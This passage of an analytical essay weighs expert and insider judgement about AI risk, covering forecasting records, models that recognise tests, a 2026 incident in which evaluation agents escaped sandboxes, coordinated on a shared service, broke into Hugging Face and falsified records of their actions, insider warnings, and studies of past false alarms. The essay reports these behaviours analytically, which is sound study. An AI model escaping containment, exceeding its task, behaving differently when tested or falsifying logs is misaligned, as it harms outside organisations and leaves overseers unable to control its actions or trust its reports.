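| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were less wrong. Insiders and relative outsiders have rarely answered the same questions about AI and had their answers checked against what happened, and this result counts against the strong conclusion that insiders judge worse. It is only one case, though, and its four results are not independent tests because they all reflect the same burst of progress in language models. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both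 groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The experts were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. People in the technology industry have sometimes expected far too much of AI. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a field and told him robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

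The institute's newer panel has already underestimated AI again. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks, because 33 per cent was only five problems out of 15. According to a note below the report, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different ones between them, so their pooled score was already 20 per cent rather than 7.

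Experts have often been surprised by what AI can do, so Ng's confidence that the capability is remote is less reassuring. But skill at short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about catastrophe, because forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Experts who underestimate progress also don't have to believe everything AI companies predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

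### Tests that a model recognises

A developer who fails to foresee an ability can still test a model's behaviour before release. Suppose a model goes through 300 tests without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1 per cent. This assumes that it behaves in use as it does in tests, which may be false if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 tests are informative, and the upper bound rises to 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in use, but the developer sees the same 300 passes as in the other cases.

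In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Over one experimental training run, the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. They also trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, which cut such behaviour from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests. The counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

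Newer measurements confirm that models can recognise tests, but this ability is hard to measure precisely. Using *EvalDetectBench*, a tool for measuring how well models tell tests from ordinary use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the most advanced models can often recognise evaluations. They also found two sources of bias in earlier work. The first was which model produced the examples of ordinary use. This accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in results and could change which model ranked as the most aware. The second was the way the question was asked, because a method that drew good answers from one model could leave another close to guessing. A company may therefore report low awareness only because its way of asking didn't suit the model.

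Tests can mislead even when the model is unaware. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" what the doctor already suspected.

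A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents recognised that they were being evaluated and broke into another company's systems to find out how the scoring worked.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it relied on sandboxes to contain them. It believed the sandboxes kept the agents off the internet and, except where it let them interact, away from each other.

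Both beliefs were wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to communicate through a shared internal service and to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. When the attack was growing fastest, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined in. In their written reasoning,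 the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

Many of these agents could not solve their tasks because the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they acted as if OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that check. The scorer made no such check, so this effort added nothing to their scores.

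OpenAI didn't notice for days that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, which had by then also gained control of part of its research systems. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public a day later.

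LeCun is right that the sandboxes were badly designed. Better ones would have stopped these agents, but would not have changed what they tried to do. LeCun also says that the agents did what their makers asked, but OpenAI had asked them to solve security exercises, not to attack another company. OpenAI's technical report treats the incident as a failure of security and also of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers had not intended.

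The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in doing this in at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small. As far as their reasoning shows, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. They wrote these plans out in their reasoning, so anyone reading it could have caught them. OpenAI later found that the automatic review it uses for its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it had not applied that review to these tests.

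After the breach, OpenAI stopped the evaluations and locked away the experimental model. It promised stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the reasoning of its agents. It also reported that the instructions and settings it uses in ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is encouraging if ordinary use resembles the test that produced the figure.

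### Two months of earlier incidents

The breach surprised even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated it and wrote about her reaction in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI's records contain signs of trouble going back to early May.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a task that needed material from the internet. Its access was blocked, and it tried but failed to get around the block. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had gained internet access, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

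On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a security evaluation and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the run. A week later the service crashed under the agents' activity. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrative control of the service. The responders took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, which also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

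The breach was therefore sudden only to people who were not watching the right signs. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen it six weeks earlier. This seems to fit what Barry Turner called an incubation period, with the facts spread among people who never put them together. The O-ring case suggests stopping when a result contradicts the analysis that justified earlier ones. That rule would have stopped work in late May, after agents that OpenAI believed were offline got online.

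OpenAI later searched the logs of the training runs behind the experimental model. It found that both the model's probing of forbidden systems and its unauthorised messages had become more frequent as training went on. The model's behaviour had been getting measurably worse since at least May, but OpenAI did not act on this until after the break-in.

These signs are clearer now than they were then. OpenAI improved its search after learning from the incident what to look for, and it hasn't published how many similar alarms were false. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the staff had correctly identified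 what was happening.

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the independent report on the agents' behaviour covers little of this earlier history. Although it includes some events from 26 June onwards, it concentrates on 7 to 13 July, the only period OpenAI asked the two research groups to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but they did not investigate the incidents during training or how OpenAI had responded. Most of the evidence on whether the failure was sudden therefore comes from OpenAI itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether the misbehaviour emerged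 suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforced it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" to the breach. The term only partly fits. Nobody had foreseen that a service for supplying software would become a meeting place for agents, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But his normal accidents also require tight coupling, which leaves little time to intervene, and OpenAI had 11 days between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to their discovery.

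Anthropic had been wrong about its safeguards too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The misconfiguration was a plainer mistake than OpenAI's, but the public did not hear of the earliest breaches for at least three months. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic later halted its external security tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

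The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that by September, Anthropic had admitted to four such breaches and Meta to one, and OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had attacked a German wiki and a widely used store of software code. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour that month and set up a system for announcing such cases. Some of the increase in reports must come from companies looking harder, so it isn't a reliable measure of how fast the incidents themselves were increasing.

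### The case for gradual failure

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best argument that AI's failures will be gradual enough to correct. In their 2025 essay, they accept that AI methods can improve abruptly, but they argue that a method has little effect until it becomes a product and people change how they work, which has usually taken decades. In August 2024, for example, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

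The delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Regulators also make companies prove that medical devices are safe. So by the time people trust AI with something important, they should have learned from many smaller mistakes it made elsewhere. Even an abrupt failure can be correctable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new limits on trading.

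This argument applies best to harm from relying on AI, such as a hospital using a bad diagnostic tool, and much less to attacks. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their answer to attackers is resilience, meaning defences spread across society, because they think rivals would soon copy any ability a government tried to restrict. The Hugging Face breach didn't require adoption either, since it happened in a test with a model that had no customers.

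In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

Yet Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their main prediction, which they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from being able to cause serious harm, and they were bad at covering their tracks. The public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. The two also argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, so companies can fix the problem if they invest enough to keep those methods ahead of the agents' abilities.

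The two months of warnings at OpenAI are good evidence for the continuity hypothesis. The agents began with a failed attempt to open a few files. An overnight change from perfect obedience to a coordinated attack would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis. OpenAI saw some of the early signs and carried on, which shows that gradual failure helps only if somebody acts on those signs.

The damage was small partly because of luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that nobody knows what would have happened if the agents had picked a bank, a hospital or a government agency with weaker security. The agents chose Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there, and nothing about that choice limited the harm.

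The evidence that agents are bad at hiding is also subject to a selection effect, because it comes only from agents that were caught. Any that covered their tracks well would be missing from the count, so the known cases would look clumsy even if agents in general were not. The incidents that outsiders uncovered make this more than a theoretical worry. The Nation reports that Reuters broke the story of the German wiki and that independent researchers found the attack on the software store, both before OpenAI acknowledged them. In these cases outsiders could still find the traces, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but the company's own disclosures were not a complete record.

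Kapoor and Narayanan say it is still an open question whether the public outcry changes how companies behave, and they accept this as a test of their framework. A fair version of that test would measure how long the next precursor lasts before someone stops the run. At OpenAI in 2026, 73 days passed between the first failed attempt on 8 May and the shutdown on 20 July.

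## Insiders who raise the alarm, and how often alarms have been right

According to the argument from insider blindness, people close to a technology tend to give reassurances whether or not a failure is coming. But in 2026 many people at the leading AI companies warned that humans might lose control of AI, and some said it might kill everyone. These insiders may see more than the argument implies, or their judgement may be unreliable in the other direction, toward too much alarm.

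### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

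This was a modest request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees did not call for a pause. The statement doesn't mention extinction either.

The signatories were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom (nearly a quarter) withheld their names even though their own bosses had signed. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison.

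The list doesn't show what share of AI company staff agree, because it leaves out everyone who read the statement and didn't sign. The signatories also disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must slow the race "to survive", while Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and asked only that companies introduce it more carefully.

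Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against the new models.

The warnings became much graver in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the 8th that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he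 did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement had over 150 million views two days later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable" on British television.

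Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone "by the end of the decade", a little over three years away, whereas Hubinger was talking about the period to 2036. So when Gary Marcus said that AI would not make humans extinct by 2030, he contradicted Hubinger less than the headlines suggested.

On 12 September Amodei himself called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he thought the Hugging Face breach could have been catastrophic if equally disobedient agents had been more capable. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach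 an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He had thought that calls to pause AI in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him within days. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators too, but did not think companies had to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law.

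### The charge that the warnings are publicity

Andrew Ng thinks the industry stokes fear to gain publicity and shape regulation, and some technology executives and investors agree. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that AI companies were emphasising security dangers because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The investor David Sacks said that companies afraid of superintelligence could agree not to build it, without first demanding their preferred regulations. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called Amodei's request to relax competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

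These critics also have financial interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Cohere would have to follow rules that its larger rivals had helped write. Anyone who dismissed the warnings because of financial interest would have to dismiss the critics' accusation for the same reason.

The newsletter Big Technology gives the main reply to the charge that these warnings are publicity. It argues that warnings of extinction are bad marketing because they invite politicians to pause data centre construction and slow AI down, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. The political reaction supports this. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies were already in "full panic" about public hostility before Coxon resigned. A day after his post, members of Congress from both parties were calling for restrictions,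 and Senator Ted Cruz, who is usually keen to beat China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

The reply is good but incomplete. The warnings caused trouble, which makes them bad marketing, but they may still have been meant as marketing, because a campaign can backfire. The reply also works better for Coxon and Hubinger than for Amodei. A researcher who announces that his employer has no plan does not seem to be marketing the company, but a chief executive can gain from rules that his company already follows.

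Karpf (2026) makes that argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he thinks Amodei believes what he writes. He thinks every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf has little faith in the outside evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from the same people who fund Anthropic. Bank supervisors can resist such pressure because the law puts them in the banks.

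Several kinds of evidence could show that a warning was insincere. Internal messages might show that the speakers privately thought the danger was invented. The warnings might have begun only when the speakers had something to sell, or stopped when they began to hurt the speakers' own interests. The speakers might support rules that burden their rivals and oppose those that burden themselves. And they might never give up anything to reduce the danger they describe.

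By these tests, Coxon looks sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also accused. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him saying that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were publicity. But this is one man's account of private conversations. Big Technology also notes that people can make a career of speaking out against AI companies, through podcasts, book deals and jobs at campaign groups.

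The company leaders' record is more mixed. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", so he didn't invent the fear to sell a product. As OpenAI grew, he talked about extinction less. OpenAI also opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024, which suggests it didn't simply want regulation, though it could still have wanted weaker regulation. In 2026 it made a real but small sacrifice by pausing some training of its newest model for a little over two weeks.

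Even proof that the warnings were insincere would not settle whether AI is dangerous. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars, but burglaries still happen. Its profit is a reason to check the burglary figures instead of relying on the salesman. No such figures exist for extinction from AI, which may be why people keep arguing about motives.

### Whether working in the industry makes people worse judges

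The science writer Philip Ball thinks people should discount what Coxon and Hubinger say, though he accepts that they spoke in good faith. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that AI researchers are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, an answer Ball says anyone could have given without inside knowledge. Ball also complains that nobody asked Hubinger where his 10 per cent figure came from.

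Both complaints are fair. Coxon's answer leaves out every step between breaking into a company and killing eight billion people, which is the gap Marcus pointed out. And listeners can't evaluate a probability without the reasoning behind it.

Ball's larger claim, that the industry makes people worse judges, needs more evidence than he offers. He mentions that Hinton's views on machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease within a decade or so dismays drug developers. These examples suggest that AI researchers are unreliable about minds and medicine, as most people who had studied neither would be. They don't show that the same researchers judge AI badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts underestimated AI progress and superforecasters underestimated it more, which suggests that AI researchers judge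 AI better than others do. But whether a capable AI could cause human extinction also depends on biology, weapons and politics, so Ball's examples do count against Hubinger's estimate.

If a career in AI makes someone a poor judge of catastrophe, people should ignore reassurances from Ng and LeCun as well as warnings from Hubinger. Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many kinds of expertise in the debate and objects to journalists deferring to the industry's optimists and pessimists while putting its critics in a "sceptics box".

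Selection is a better explanation of how the worried insiders could be wrong, and it also explains the confidence of nuclear engineers. People who already feared AI founded some of the AI companies and have been hiring each other ever since. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalls that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have always presented their company as the more safety-minded one. A company with that reputation attracts worried applicants, just as a reactor builder attracts confident ones. Hubinger, for example, was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, written before Anthropic existed, about how a trained model could pursue goals that its developers never intended. He may have good reasons for his estimate, but his fear did not come from seeing what Anthropic had built.

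When a worried person takes a job at such a company, the people around them are likely to agree with them. Axios describes Anthropic employees who watch the models improve all day and spend their nights and weekends with "similar AI obsessives", discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world". Its members read the same essays and hear each other's estimates. In Lennart Sjöberg's example, expert teams' estimates converged once they saw each other's work. The same applies here, so 50 employees who all say "more than 10 per cent" may represent only a few independent judgments. Coxon gave some direct evidence of this sort of pressure when he told Axios that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it helps people justify pushing ahead.

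If the most frightened employees keep leaving, a company that began with worried recruits could become more confident without anybody changing their mind. Coxon was not the first to leave in 2026. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports the departure of Mrinank Sharma, who was afraid of several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one.

The most informative insiders are those whose views changed on the job. A few of them commented under the July statement. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years measuring AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace had still been "a shock". Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had repeatedly surprised her over a decade, even as she kept revising her predictions. Self-selection doesn't easily explain their surprise. But both were surprised by how fast AI improves, and neither described learning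 anything about whether it would turn on people.

### What staff can see and what they infer

AI company staff have information that outsiders lack. Axios points out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later models months in advance. But much of what Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei said went beyond what they could have seen. The table sorts some of their statements by their basis.

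| Statement | What it rests on | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when people are testing them (Coxon) | Daily work with the models | Test the models, as outside researchers already do |
| Executives are more afraid in private than in public (Coxon) | Private conversations | Survey senior staff anonymously |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | His job | Ask Anthropic to publish what it has |
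| Companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (Coxon) | A fear about the future, since he had not seen Anthropic do so | Examine safety decisions from inside the company |
| In 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet (Amodei) | Extrapolation from one incident | Measure the agents' abilities until September 2027 |
| AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade (Hubinger) | Personal judgement | No known method |

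The first three statements deserve considerable trust, because the speakers were in a position to know and could be shown to be wrong if they were. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is especially credible, since it embarrasses his employer. It is also arguably more important than his percentage, because the lack of a plan is enough to alarm anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years rather than centuries from now, even without his estimate.

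Ten years without extinction wouldn't settle the estimate either. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction by 2036 is 10 per cent, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until then. If Ng is right, that chance is practically 100 per cent. Survival would therefore favour Ng over Hubinger by only about 1.1 to 1.

### Forty-five public alarms

Nobody can check the estimate directly, so it helps to look at how alarms about other technologies turned out. In *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), one of the first systematic studies of the question, Edward Lawless, a chemist at the Midwest Research Institute, examined 45 episodes in which a technology alarmed the public. His cases include the drug thalidomide, which deformed thousands of babies, and the American cranberry scare of 1959, when traces of a weedkiller in part of the crop ruined sales just before Thanksgiving.

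Lawless found that in over a quarter of the 45 cases the threat was smaller than the technology's opponents had said, and that in over half it was probably greater than proponents had admitted. People had mostly ignored the early warning signs in 18 cases (40 per cent).

On these figures, proponents understated the danger about twice as often as opponents exaggerated it. Both could happen in the same case. If a company says a chemical harms nobody, campaigners say it will kill 10,000 people, and it kills 200, the case counts as both an understatement and an exaggeration. So the figures don't show that the alarm was true in three quarters of the cases and false in the rest.

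Unlike Barry Turner, who studied only disasters, Lawless included alarms that came to little, which makes his 40 per cent a more useful figure for ignored warnings. But a case had to become a public controversy to get into his study. If experts correctly said in 1960 that a new plastic was harmless, and nobody challenged them, the case would not appear. His figures therefore describe reassurances that somebody had challenged in public, which are probably wrong more often than the rest. Ng's and LeCun's reassurances about AI belong in that group, since people have challenged them very publicly.

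His two sides also don't correspond to insiders and outsiders. Proponents were often insiders, but so were some of their opponents. Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to accept the manufacturer's safety data, was a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration.

Verdicts on alarms can also change. In 1969 the US banned the sweetener cyclamate after rats that ate a mixture containing it developed bladder tumours. Fifteen years later, government scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that it did not show cyclamate causes cancer. Someone who judged the alarm in 1977 could easily have counted it as correct.

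### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Opponents of regulation often say that authorities keep acting on dangers that turn out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if authorities had acted against the supposed risk and later evidence showed that it did not exist or was minor.

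Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms: the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease; the American campaign against swine flu in 1976; the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin; and, as far as consumers' health was concerned, the restrictions on irradiated food. Hansen and his colleagues found that some of the other risks were real and that the evidence on others was still undecided. In some cases nobody had regulated anything. In others, critics had defined the risk too narrowly or had complained about a trade-off between two risks, such as using chlorine to kill germs in drinking water when it can also form harmful by-products.

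Four out of 88, or less than 5 per cent, is the share of alleged false alarms that met a strict definition, not the rate at which alarms are false. The definition excludes a scientist's warning of a danger that doesn't exist if the authorities rightly ignored it, though that is a false alarm in the ordinary sense. It also excludes undecided cases, some of which will turn out to be false. On regulation, Hansen and his colleagues concluded that the fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

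Their result is still useful against anyone who cites a long list of past scares to show that people always exaggerate new dangers. When checked, most items on such lists turn out not to be clear cases of exaggeration. Extinction from AI would currently belong with the undecided cases.

The swine flu campaign shows the harm a genuine false alarm can do. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, which implies roughly 400 cases. The false alarm doesn't prove that the experts who raised it had reasoned badly. If they had correctly put the chance of an epidemic at 10 per cent, their alarm would have been false nine times in ten,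 and the same is true of Hubinger's alarm.

### Recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for the July statement comes from biology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

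By 1974 it had become much easier to join DNA from different species, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. That July Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. The experiments included adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that lacked them. The scientists said nobody knew how great the dangers were, and they didn't claim that a disaster was likely.

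In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that some experiments should not go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines the following year.

Outsiders then became more worried than the scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and asked a panel of residents, none of them biologists in the field, to study the question. After months of study, the panel recommended letting the research continue with some extra safeguards.

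Meanwhile the biologists ran tests that could have confirmed their fears. They found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979. Watson came to regret signing the letter. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident.

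The insiders raised an alarm that turned out to be exaggerated, then corrected it themselves within about five years. The tests are the best reason to trust that correction, even if the insiders were biased both times, first by anxiety and later by their wish to get back to work. A mouse that stays healthy is evidence whatever the researcher hopes for, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment.

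The AI warnings are harder to resolve than Berg's. His group named particular experiments, while the signatories of the July statement asked for tools to slow a whole field. Biologists could test the danger on mice in sealed labs. AI companies can test whether a model disobeys, but they have no small, safe version of a superintelligence to experiment on, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test that was supposed to be sealed. Most of the biologists also worked at universities and had little money at stake in 1974. Berg concluded from this that scientists at publicly funded institutions should raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

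### What lists of famous failures leave out

Books about expert error usually consist of reassurances that failed. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), for example, has 14 case studies, mostly of warnings that people ignored for too long. In one, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported on the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban a century later. Reading such cases together makes it seem that experts are nearly always wrong when they say something is safe.

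An invented example shows why the impression is misleading. Suppose experts assess 10,000 new technologies, 100 of which will cause serious harm. They give reassurances about 95 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and raise the alarm about the rest.

| | Serious harm follows | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reassure | 60 | 9,405 | 9,465 |
| Experts raise the alarm | 40 | 495 | 535 |
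| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A historian who studies the 100 disasters will find that experts had given reassurances before 60 of them. But experts gave 9,465 reassurances in all, so only about 0.6 per cent were wrong. Studying only disasters makes a reassurance look about 100 times more likely to be wrong than it is, because it leaves out the 9,405 cases in which experts gave a reassurance and no disaster followed. A critic of regulation could make the opposite mistake by collecting only the experts' 495 false alarms, which outnumber their justified ones by about 12 to 1.

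A reassurance can be right 99.4 per cent of the time and still be weak evidence, because it lowers the chance that a technology will cause serious harm only from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. An alarm raises that chance from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, even though most alarms are false.

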